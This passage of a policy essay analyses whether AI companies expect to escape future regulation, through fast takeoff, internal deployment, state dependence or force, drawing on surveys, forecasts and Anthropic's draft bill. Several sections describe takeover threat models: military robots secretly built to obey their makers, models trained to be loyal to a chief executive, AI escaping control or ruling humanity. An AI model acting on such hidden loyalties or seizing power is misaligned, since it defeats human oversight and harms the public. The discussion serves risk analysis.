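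A leader in the middle of an intelligence explosion would not stop, though. Near the end of Gan's 18 months, the leader covers about a sixth of the whole distance each month. A follower that was behind by half the distance would gain only about a twentieth of the whole each month from copying, and less than that from its own research, so it would fall further behind. Gan chose the copying rate to fit the scenario's assumptions, and the follower could keep up if the real rate were several times higher.

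Rivals can copy the leader more directly by training a model on the answers of the leader's model (distillation) or by stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) mentions both, and considers it unclear whether even an intelligence explosion would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. It also acknowledges that developers may use AI to protect themselves reliably against cyberattacks. Distillation works only if the leader lets outsiders use its model. Leaks may also become rarer if AI systems replace employees who could take secrets to a competitor.

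The small gap between today's rivals is therefore strong evidence against a lasting lead if takeoff is slow, but much weaker evidence if it is fast. However, a company may only need to stay ahead until the state can no longer penalize it. Some ways of avoiding a penalty also work even if every rival is just as capable.

### Moving faster than the courts

A company can escape a rule most easily by acting before anyone can apply it. Suppose the developer that skipped its three months of tests puts the model to work in January, and a regulator orders it in December to withdraw the model. If progress is ten times as fast as today, the company will by then have made about nine years of progress at today's pace, and it probably won't need the January model anymore. Withdrawing that model would change little if it had already helped build its successors.

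A company could move beyond a regulator's reach without secrecy, force, or a lead over other companies. Five equally matched developers could all escape the same regulator's control, so competition between them does not help the state regulate them.

Speed helps a company much less against a fine than against an order to stop. If the state can still enforce the law against the company in six years, it can fine the company then for what it did this year, and the company may be richer and more able to pay. Speed protects the company from fines only if it uses the time to become stronger in some other way. The company therefore gains most from speed when the law relies on ordering it to stop and the order comes late.

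A government could prepare its orders in advance. Chan and colleagues suggest agreeing procedures with data centre operators, including ways to pause particular AI research workloads. A pause that an operator can carry out in an afternoon does not have to wait for a trial, although somebody still has to notice that it is needed.

### Keeping the best systems inside the company

A company can make its lead in AI harder to notice by not releasing its most capable system. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies, and think some may never be released. A system that can do AI research may be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product, especially if the leading company can use it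 to extend its lead. Selling it would also show competitors what the company can do.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how capabilities could rise quickly in the laboratory while the wider economy changes slowly. Outside observers would see little until the company decided to release something. A regulator watching prices, jobs and products could conclude that nothing unusual was happening.

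In the expected penalty calculation, hiding lowers p, the chance that a state that keeps its authority punishes the company, but it need not change s, the chance that the state keeps its authority. The government could punish the company but does not know that it has a reason to. Hiding is therefore easier to reverse than the other ways of escaping, since one employee could end it by talking to a regulator.

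The law may already cover some internal use of AI. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 laws and proposals in the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could in most cases be read to mean more than a public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly include internal use. But regulators need information to enforce these rules, and Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify what the company has to report. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model that they use themselves, with a third party checking that they comply.

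A company also needs money while it keeps its best product off the market. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a public share offering in November 2026, the largest on record. Investors who provide that much expect to hear how the company is using it. The company could reassure them by selling last year's model and keeping this year's for itself, at least while last year's is still good enough to compete.

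Secrecy also becomes harder once the company uses its hidden AI for more than improving the next system. Few outsiders will notice that work, but they will notice if the company starts building factories or taking over markets. A company that relies on secrecy has to be strong enough to resist regulators by then.

### Becoming too useful to punish

Cotra argues that a state may need AI to protect itself from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need it to find and repair security flaws as fast as other AI systems can discover them. Auditors may come to need it against automated fraud, and the police against armed drones. If one company's AI is far better than anyone else's, only that company's AI may be good enough to defend against it, and the police and the army may end up relying on a company they are supposed to be able to control.

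A prosecutor would then have to consider that the company might switch off its service. This threat works only if the government already relies on the AI for essential work and no other supplier is good enough to take over. A lasting lead therefore matters more here than speed alone. The government can switch to a rival's model that is three months behind if it works nearly as well. But if those three months amount to a sixteenfold difference, the second-best model may be useless against an attacker who has the best one.

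*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This keeps a government from depending on one company, as long as the providers stay close in capability. Cotra would also like to keep several companies at the same level, but notes that this would be hard to arrange and that a tighter race leaves each company less room to make its AI safe.

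Even a government with no other supplier may need only the AI, not its owners. It could take over the data centres and the weights, keep the staff and dismiss the management. A company that the government depends on could therefore be nationalised rather than allowed to ignore regulation. The owners are safe from this only if they control the AI in a way that the state cannot take over. Cotra's example is a model that the company has trained to be loyal to the company's values or its chief executive's orders. A government that relied on such a model would be like one run by foreign double agents. Cotra therefore wants companies to be required to train their models to obey the law, with internal controls that stop executives from secretly changing this.

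Dependence can also reduce a penalty without removing it. A government that needs its main AI supplier too much to bankrupt it may still be able to fine it $10 billion. In the earlier example, where the developer hoped to gain $50 billion by skipping its tests, that fine would not deter it.

### Resisting by force

The most demanding way for a company to avoid a penalty is to become able to defeat the government that enforces it. Cotra thinks it plausible that a company with exclusive access to a huge superintelligent workforce could quickly develop weapons that threaten the US military. Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to seize power, such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They point out that even a dictator today relies on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. A small group with enough AI systems and robots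 would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

Building weapons takes more than good designs. Chan and colleagues mention the time that experiments take and the need to create supply chains for specialised materials. New chips and data centres also take years to build. A private arms programme would therefore advance more slowly than software and be hard to hide.

A company could avoid needing its own weapons factories by getting the state to build the weapons. Davidson and colleagues describe military robots that pass their security tests but are secretly built to obey the leaders of the AI project that created them, and later carry out a coup. The company needs no army of its own, but inspectors have to miss the hidden instructions every time, and the armed forces have to give the robots enough power to carry out the coup. Hacking also requires little physical production, though an attack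 on a government's computers does not by itself stop the police from entering the company's offices.

Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI, argues in *AGI and World Government* (2026) that a company is less likely than a government project or a group of governments to use its AI to take control of the world. It reasons that the company's own government starts with far more physical force, can monitor the company, and can take control of it, or threaten to, once the danger is clear. A government that expects to lose this ability later has a reason to use it early.

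Forethought adds that the leading project would become more powerful relative to the rest of the world if it could keep improving its AI without outside help. At present a developer relies on outsiders for nearly everything. Other companies make its chips and often run its data centres, and investors pay for both. An intelligence explosion driven by software may not need new chips, but the existing ones need electricity, which a government can cut off. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might give the government more information about their internal systems in return for energy and better security, which makes sense only if they need the state's help.

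Economic growth may be a more peaceful route to the same kind of strength. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without acting aggressively or breaking international norms. It leaves aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. A company would have to reckon with intervention, because it has to grow inside a country whose government can tax it or seize its assets at any point.

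### How likely people think a takeover is

A few people have estimated the probability of the extreme case, in which company leaders take control of much more than their own legal affairs. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay from Forethought's newsletter, gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Heads of government play a part in most of that 23%. It is likeliest to happen because an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or because an elected leader allies with a leading AI company.

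Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%. The figure is this low mainly because the company's own government can notice the danger in time and is strong enough to act on it. The author gives wide ranges around these numbers, which come from combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that humanity avoids a takeover by AI itself. They say the chance would be higher if they included takeovers by small groups. Their scenario assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive wants power. The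 group admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, because a chief executive who cannot check the AI's goals cannot be sure that it is loyal to him. The group also thinks that a sufficiently concerned government should be able to prevent such a takeover.

All these figures are personal judgments. No one has seen a company attempt anything like this, so the figures can't be checked against past cases. The evidence is weak enough that estimates within a single team vary by a factor of ten.

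These estimates also measure something different from a developer's chance of escaping a fine. Escaping a fine takes much less power than controlling the world, so it is more likely than a takeover. On the other hand, the 8% covers every AI company and any date this century, while the developer deciding about its tests cares only about its own chance in the next few years. The developer may also escape in a way that the 8% leaves out. If it had helped a president take control, it would probably never have to pay the fine, even though the state could still collect it.

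## How many developers expect to gain such power

The estimates of a company takeover came mostly from researchers outside the companies. What a developer does depends on its own forecast, and the people who work for one may hold four beliefs that are easy to confuse:

1. A fast takeoff is likely.
2. Whoever is ahead when it starts will stay ahead.
3. A company, and not a state, will hold the power that results.
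4. Future law will therefore not bind our company.

Only the expectation of outgrowing the state makes a developer discount a future rule. A researcher could be certain of a fast takeoff and still expect the government to seize the leading project halfway through. The company would then be under tighter control than any carmaker.

Someone can also find every step fairly plausible and still discount the law very little. Suppose an employee sees a 50% chance of a fast takeoff, a 50% chance that the leader then stays ahead, and a 40% chance that this leader is a company the state cannot control. Multiplied together, these give a 10% chance that some company outgrows the state. If the employee works for one of three evenly matched companies, the chance that it is their own is about 3%. The $3 billion expected penalty in the earlier example falls to $2.7 billion if the state could no longer punish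 any company once one outgrew it, and to $2.9 billion if it could still punish the others. The employee would have to be about 93% sure of each step for the state's chance of keeping its authority to fall to 20%.

The discount could be larger for two reasons. If a strict law passes only after a fast takeoff, the state's chance of still being able to enforce it is 80% instead of 90%. A company may also escape an order to stop by moving faster than the regulator, even without a lasting lead. An employee who expects a fast takeoff could then conclude directly that the law won't matter.

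### Expecting a fast takeoff

The most detailed evidence of what people inside the companies think comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at one of five frontier companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and four had left one. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

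Field and colleagues recruited a non-random sample through papers and conference workshops on self-improving AI, and through recommendations and contacts from a training programme in AI safety. Researchers who did not take the subject seriously were less likely to be found this way or to agree to an hour-long interview. The first author alone devised the categories for the answers, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the answers into them for the charts. The interviews are good evidence of which views exist and what reasons people give for them, but they cannot show how common each view is among AI researchers in general.

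Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself. These answers don't establish that most expected a fast takeoff, because the interviewers defined an intelligence explosion without saying how long it would take, and a person can worry about something they think unlikely. Sixteen transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about computing power. One company researcher expected the change to be gradual and visible, and objected to the idea that someone would suddenly get self-improvement to work.

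Researchers at the companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Everyone interviewed at a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed the subject, and one said that the company's leaders raised it. A student said that raising it in a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One former company researcher attributed the difference to having seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, whose investors reward big promises, and academics advance their careers by finding fault.

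Views inside the companies matter more to the argument about regulation, because the companies decide whether to run the tests. Some companies may not expect to gain such power. A professor from China told the interviewers that Chinese AI firms "just want to use AI to make some money", and several participants described Europeans as similarly sceptical. If they are right, the belief would be concentrated in a handful of American companies, which are also the most likely to lead AI development.

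The interviews are more than a year old, and expectations seem to have risen since. Teslo (2026), who had arrived in San Francisco three weeks before writing *Handing over humanity*, reports that many circles there thought self-improving AI might be only months away. This is one newcomer's impression of a city where many people work on AI.

Anthropic has asked its staff about capabilities more systematically. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the employees surveyed expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The comparison covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026).

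Even if AI does 80% of a company's research, the company may not get an intelligence explosion, because the remaining human tasks can delay the rest, as in Tadepalli's model. The survey's main findings are about abilities, work and unemployment. An employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may still expect to be subject to taxes and court orders in 2031.

Outsiders gave much later dates for a much harder milestone. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a panel's forecasts of when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) said 2047. The two sets of answers do not contradict each other, because a single brilliant discovery could come decades before AI outdoes the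 best lawyers, accountants and teachers. Neither set shows how fast AI would advance once it had taken over its own development, since a takeoff that starts in 2050 could still be over in months.

Employees' economic forecasts are less dramatic. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* describes a survey of about 560 people, including economists, forecasters and employees of frontier AI companies, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The median respondent in every group, including the company employees, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of about 2.5% a year. Few people who were confident of an imminent fast takeoff would predict such ordinary growth. However, a minority may have expected far more growth than the median respondent, and a takeoff could begin inside a laboratory well before it affected national accounts.

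### Expecting the leader to stay ahead

In six of Field and colleagues' 25 transcripts, researchers worried that automated AI research would concentrate power, because whoever had it first could speed up faster than anyone else could catch up. Participant 8, who used to work at a frontier company, thought the winner would take everything and gain permanent control over how AI develops. The interviewers had asked about risks in general, so the other 19 may have been thinking about other risks rather than rejecting this view.

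More participants expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, which could help a leading company stay ahead. In Field and colleagues' headline figure, 17 of 25 expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments. The detailed results support this less strongly. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about AI that can speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep it internal, a fifth expected them to release it, and the rest thought it would depend on factors such as company culture or government action.

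The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 transcripts, was that releasing such a system would help competitors. Another, given in ten, was that computing power is scarce and might be more useful for research than for serving customers. But the need for money also came up in ten transcripts, as a reason to release the system. A startup founder said that companies have to "raise another $20 billion every year", so they have to show investors growing revenue. In three transcripts, researchers doubted that a company could keep its advantage anyway, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries.

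Anthropic made a much stronger prediction to investors. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck in which the company forecast that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A company raising money has a reason to say this, because if the leaders can't be caught, an investor who waits for the next round may miss the only chance to own part of one.

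In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still within a few months of one another, as Cotra observed. The deck may only have meant that new companies would be unable to catch up, but there is evidence against that too. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that Raschka found to be about three months behind a leading American one, comes from a company founded in 2023. The forecast was about the rounds of training after 2026, so it could still come true, particularly if a fast takeoff starts while the gaps are small. But the evidence so far counts against it as a description of ordinary progress.

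Elon Musk made a similar forecast about a rival. In January 2018, when he was still co-chair of OpenAI, he wrote that without immediate and dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". That December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google at 0% unless it changed dramatically. OpenAI (2024) published both emails. OpenAI then raised far more money, so his prediction of what would happen without a dramatic change was never tested. Still, a well-funded competitor could evidently close Google's lead, and an insider with good information had come close to ruling that out.

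### Expecting a company, and not a state, to hold the power

Participant 4, a researcher at a frontier company, did not think a developer could simply keep AI capable of automating research from the public. "The US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them", the participant told Field and colleagues. In seven transcripts, participants expected the government to push against such withholding, though some imagined slower pressure through reporting requirements, evaluations and guaranteed access for government agencies.

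Participants 4 and 8 could both be right. The first project to automate AI research might gain a lead that nobody can close, and the government might then take the project over. Participant 8's warning would have come true, but a state would hold the power. It is often unclear from the interviews whether participants had a company or a state in mind, because Field and colleagues counted a fear of any single company, country or group getting too far ahead as a fear of concentrated power. Participants who expected "internal" use also generally meant that the public would not get the system, and many may have assumed that the government would.

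As early as 2017, two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, discussed the possibility that one person could gain such power. They were negotiating with Musk over a new for-profit company that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. On 20 September they wrote to him and Sam Altman that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control, but the negotiation had made them doubt that. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They agreed with Musk that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, and thought it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

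The email shows that the founders thought the person in control of an AI company might become extraordinarily powerful. They wanted to guard against this with a different ownership structure, and they did not mention courts or governments as a check. But the email was about ownership, so they had little reason to discuss legal enforcement. They also admitted that they had barely thought about the consequences of success, because doing so had seemed "hubristic".

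Two months earlier, however, Brockman had written down a different path for the organisation. It would stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then become a for-profit company that also made hardware, and finally turn into a "Government project (when: ??)". So at least one founder expected the state to take over, or to be invited in, if the work succeeded. OpenAI released these emails while Musk was suing it, to show that he had wanted control for himself, so it may have chosen them selectively. But the emails were written long before the lawsuit, and their writers were not addressing the public.

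Nine years later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, discussed who might use AI to seize power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) listed AI companies, including his own, after several kinds of government. He thought companies were a less likely source of the danger than governments because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He also cautioned that nothing in the essay was meant to communicate certainty "or even likelihood".

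Most other leaders who talk about concentrated power worry about somebody else having it. Musk and the other OpenAI founders worried about Hassabis. In August 2026 Altman, who now runs OpenAI, warned about AI in the hands of a few powerful players. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* notes that people thought he meant Amodei. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented his company's plan for widely available superintelligence as protection against a future run by a handful of companies and governments.

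None of these men was predicting that his own company would dominate. Their fears are weak evidence that they think a company could, but each fear is also a convenient argument for buying from the speaker instead of the rival. Altman and Brockman made the commercial argument themselves in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, writing that competition helps prevent power from becoming concentrated.

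A company that fears that a rival will become dominant may still discount the law, since it could escape the fine even if it lost the race. So developers with some reason to discount future rules may outnumber those that expect to win.

### Expecting AI systems to hold the power

A public dispute over who will be in charge broke out in late November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, citing unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. The article also cited Amodei's past remarks in favour of leaving life-critical decisions to AI, and quoted Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejecting the idea that people should give up control.

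Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei opposed letting AI govern, but thought that letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug could save many lives.

This quarrel was about handing decisions to AI systems, and neither side discussed which company or state would control those systems, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic expects to be more powerful than the government. AI systems that faithfully applied laws passed by a parliament might make those laws harder than ever for companies to break. But if the systems secretly obeyed the company that trained them, giving them authority would give that company authority.

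Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks the expectation extends far beyond Anthropic. He calls it a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of governing bodies and companies. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share this view because the outcome seems inevitable to them, whether or not they think it is good. If the forecast is right, the companies will lose control along with everyone else. Teslo heard the same from an unnamed employee of a big AI company, who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it better than the one he feared most, that everyone might die.

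Some of Anthropic's safety researchers also fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He added that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

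Judging by what people in the industry say, far more of them expect rule by AI, or disaster, than expect their own company to be safe and rich after the law can no longer be enforced. A developer who expects to lose control of AI may also expect never to pay a fine, but still has a strong reason to run safety tests.

Developers that expect to gain such power might not admit it. A chief executive who privately expected to become stronger than the government would be foolish to say so while the government could still enforce the law against the company. Mills reported that some AI leaders already worried that talk of handing over decisions was feeding a public backlash. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, noted that Amodei's denial came a week after Anthropic's shares began trading, on a day when they fell below their opening price. Amodei accused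 his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they praised human control without making their products any different.

Companies gain from telling investors that the leader will be impossible to catch, so such statements probably exaggerate how many people believe it. Companies also have a reason to assure voters and regulators that they will always obey the law, so their public silence about escaping it is weak evidence that they don't expect to. The 2017 emails are better evidence than either, because their writers were trying to persuade one another in private, but they show the views of four people at one company nine years ago.

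### Expecting the law not to bind

Field and colleagues did not ask their participants whether future law would bind their employers. Their 14 core questions covered how AI might automate research, whether companies would release such systems, and what risks and safeguards the participants saw. Anthropic's published findings and the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone do not cover whether future law would bind developers either. So there is no percentage to report for how many developers expect to escape future law, which is the belief that matters most here. Twenty of the 25 participants called automated AI research a grave risk, but that figure does not measure this belief.

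One strong hint in the interviews is that participants in 17 transcripts feared AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, with regulation trailing behind. Nearly three times as many transcripts raised this fear as raised the concentration of power. Field and colleagues call the problem an adaptation lag, and it would let a company escape an order to stop.

The participants raised it as a worry about society, however, and many wanted governments to act on it. Almost all favoured measures that would let outsiders see what the companies are doing, such as mandatory reports on how much research AI has taken over. They were split over red lines, which are limits that would trigger a major response from governments or developers when crossed. One company researcher thought that verifying everyone's compliance would be "a nightmare", and some participants thought that enforcement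 would need unjustifiable surveillance. A developer could share these doubts about whether a government would notice a violation, or be willing to do what enforcement takes, without expecting to be able to defy a government that had caught it.

Many employees behave as if they expect governments to remain able to restrain their companies. In July 2026 more than 1,200 people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI down if it began to advance beyond human control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who made similar appeals in September because they believed they could not safely slow the race on their own. In January Amodei had written that he firmly believed government action would be necessary "to some extent", but he wanted the rules to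 be limited until there was stronger evidence of danger.

Someone who thought the government was bound to become powerless would have little reason to ask it to slow AI development. But the petitioners may believe that the government is powerful now and will soon lose that power, which would explain their urgency. Most of them also do not decide whether to delay a model by three months.

A better survey would question the developers' executives. It might ask them to suppose that a court fines their company $10 billion in 2032 for something it does this year, and to estimate the chance that the court will be able to collect. The question would need to specify that the government is determined to collect, since an executive might otherwise answer 50% just because they expect a friendly president. Honest answers would be hard to get from the heads of five well-known companies, even in an anonymous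 survey. It may be easier to infer what they believe from which rules they take seriously, and which they ignore, when obeying would slow them down.

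## What the belief predicts about conduct, and what developers have done

If executives will not say whether they expect to escape future law, their companies' conduct may be some evidence. A developer that gave future law no weight would spend almost nothing on shaping rules that take effect after it expects to outgrow the state. It would still obey this year's court orders, because the state can enforce them, but it would accept an enormous penalty due in ten years for a small concession today. It would keep its best systems inside the company, where they could speed up its research without attracting attention. If it could escape a strict rule only by outgrowing the state before the rule took effect, it would also hurry as the date approached.

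Only a developer that is nearly certain of outgrowing the state would behave this way. In the earlier example, a law against skipping tests costs the developer an expected $3 billion if the state is sure to keep its authority (s = 1), so lowering the chance of the law by one percentage point is worth $30 million. At s = 0.2, it is worth $6 million. A $10 million lobbying campaign that lowers the chance by one point is therefore worth the money at s = 1 but not at s = 0.2. If the campaign lowers the chance by five points, it is worth the money in both cases, so a developer that discounts the law by 80% may still have reason to lobby against it.

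Anthropic's conduct is the easiest to check, because the company published a long prospectus before selling shares in November 2026 and Politico obtained a bill that Anthropic had drafted. But Anthropic calls for regulation more often than most developers, so the others may behave differently.

### How a threatened rule can speed a developer up

A developer that expects to outgrow the state before a rule takes effect may become less careful when threatened with it, whereas a company would normally become more careful. Suppose a strict AI law will take effect in three years, and the developer sees some chance of outgrowing the state by then. It might reason as follows.

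1. If the developer is still within the state's reach in three years, the law will cost it a great deal in licences, tests and taxes on its winnings.
2. If it has outgrown the state by then, the law will cost it nothing.
3. Skipping three months of tests now makes it slightly more likely to outgrow the state in time.
4. So the more the law would cost, the more the developer gains by skipping the tests.

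Against this, the developer may have to pay a penalty for skipping them, but only if it fails to escape. Let B be the total cost of the law to a developer that is still within reach, e the chance of escaping if it runs the tests, and d the amount by which skipping them raises that chance. As before, p × F is the expected penalty for skipping the tests when the state can enforce the law. The law makes the developer keener to skip the tests than it would be with no law at all if

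d × B > (1 − e − d) × p × F

Suppose e is 20%, d is two percentage points and p × F is $3 billion, so the right-hand side is $2.34 billion. If the law would cost the developer $50 billion, hurrying is worth $1 billion and the law still deters, but at $200 billion hurrying is worth $4 billion and the law backfires. The law backfires once its cost passes $117 billion, which is far less than the government would take by taxing away most of a $5 trillion prize. A developer that already thinks it has an 80% chance of escape has less to fear from the penalty, so its threshold falls to $27 billion.

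A coming law makes a developer speed up only if hurrying could change the outcome. If the law takes effect next month, no developer can outgrow the state in time. A developer that is certain to outgrow the state years before the law takes effect also has no reason to hurry, so one that gives future law no weight at all does not speed up because of it. The developers that speed up are those that take the law seriously and think they might narrowly outgrow the state before it takes effect.

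Companies also hurry for ordinary reasons. Builders apply for permits before a stricter building code takes effect because the old code will still cover buildings already approved. An AI developer might rush to finish a model for the same reason if the law exempts existing models. A law that covers old and new models alike would distinguish the two motives, because it would remove this ordinary reason to hurry but not the one held by a developer that hopes to outgrow the state.

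A threat of intervention can slow companies down too. Fortune (2026) reported that David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, thinks the government's reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research. The article suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release a model. But a company that hesitates to release a model can still use it for its own research. The arithmetic shows only that a rule could backfire. A real developer's response would depend on its investors and forecasts.

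*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes another way for a rule to backfire. In one of its short stories, a licensing law bans the useful open-source models, so everyone has to buy from the largest AI companies. Their profits double, and they end up dictating policy to a government in decline. The rule itself helps the companies outgrow the state, whether or not they hurry. The story is meant to illustrate a pattern, not to forecast events.

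### Lobbying and Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic works to shape the law. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that it has taken part in politics through contributions, advocacy and support for political organisations, and will probably continue. Anthropic also said that the rules it calls for could slow its growth. A company that expected to ignore the law would have little reason to try to shape it.

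Such a company loses nothing by calling for a distant rule, though, and may gain goodwill. Its support is better evidence when the rule will apply soon. Lansing notes that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed the far weaker SB 53, which took effect in 2026. Amodei has since replied to critics that the company argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when this was politically risky (reply reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

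Anthropic's draft federal bill is more revealing, because the company chose the terms. Politico published the confidential text in October 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

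The draft would also override some state AI laws. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators to assess developers, but Anthropic's would not require the evaluators to have a licence. The court would decide "without deference" to the evaluators or the Commerce Department, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim thinks the draft handles security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

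An Anthropic spokesperson called these "sensible policies" and said the company had been advocating them since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said lawmakers had asked what the company's proposals would look like as a bill. He considered the power to halt a model substantial and wanted to guard it against abuse, but not with conditions so strict that the government could never use it. He said the risk thresholds came from California law, and that some members of Congress would not pass a bill that left both the states and the federal government free to regulate as they liked. He also promised to revise the part that overrides state laws.

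Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino at length and disagrees with him. Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to block a dangerous model and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI are impossible to undo.

The draft is hard to reconcile with fully discounting future regulation. A company gains from locking in lenient rules only if stricter ones would otherwise have bound it. Hashim mentions that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks AI may become fully able to improve itself in 2027. If the company expected this to free it from the law soon afterwards, it would not need to make the law hard to tighten in 2030.

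But the draft does fit a less extreme belief. A developer that thinks it needs another two or three years to outgrow the state should worry most about an order to stop, and the draft makes such an order harder to obtain. Hashim's simpler explanation is that the administration had already targeted Anthropic and the company wanted to protect itself. A business that never expected to outgrow the state would want the same protection.

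A company may lobby against a law because it expects to live under it for decades, or because it wants to delay the law until it no longer matters. One could tell which by watching what the company gives up in negotiations. Suppose Congress offered to keep stop orders difficult to issue until 2030 in return for fines ten times as large from 2032. A company that expected to remain subject to the law would hesitate, while one that expected to outgrow the state would accept at once.

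Managers who thought only about the next few quarters would accept too, but they would also neglect distant commercial gains, which a developer that discounts only future regulation would still pursue. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, an investment that takes years to pay off, so short-sightedness is not a good explanation of its conduct.

### Court cases and warnings to investors

Anthropic has also gone to court against the government. It refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August 2026, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

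The company evidently takes the state's present power seriously. It told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, so it has reason to fight even if it gives no thought to the 2030s. It would be more informative if the company refused an inexpensive settlement with the government because the ruling would set a precedent for the next twenty years. The company would then probably expect that precedent to bind it.

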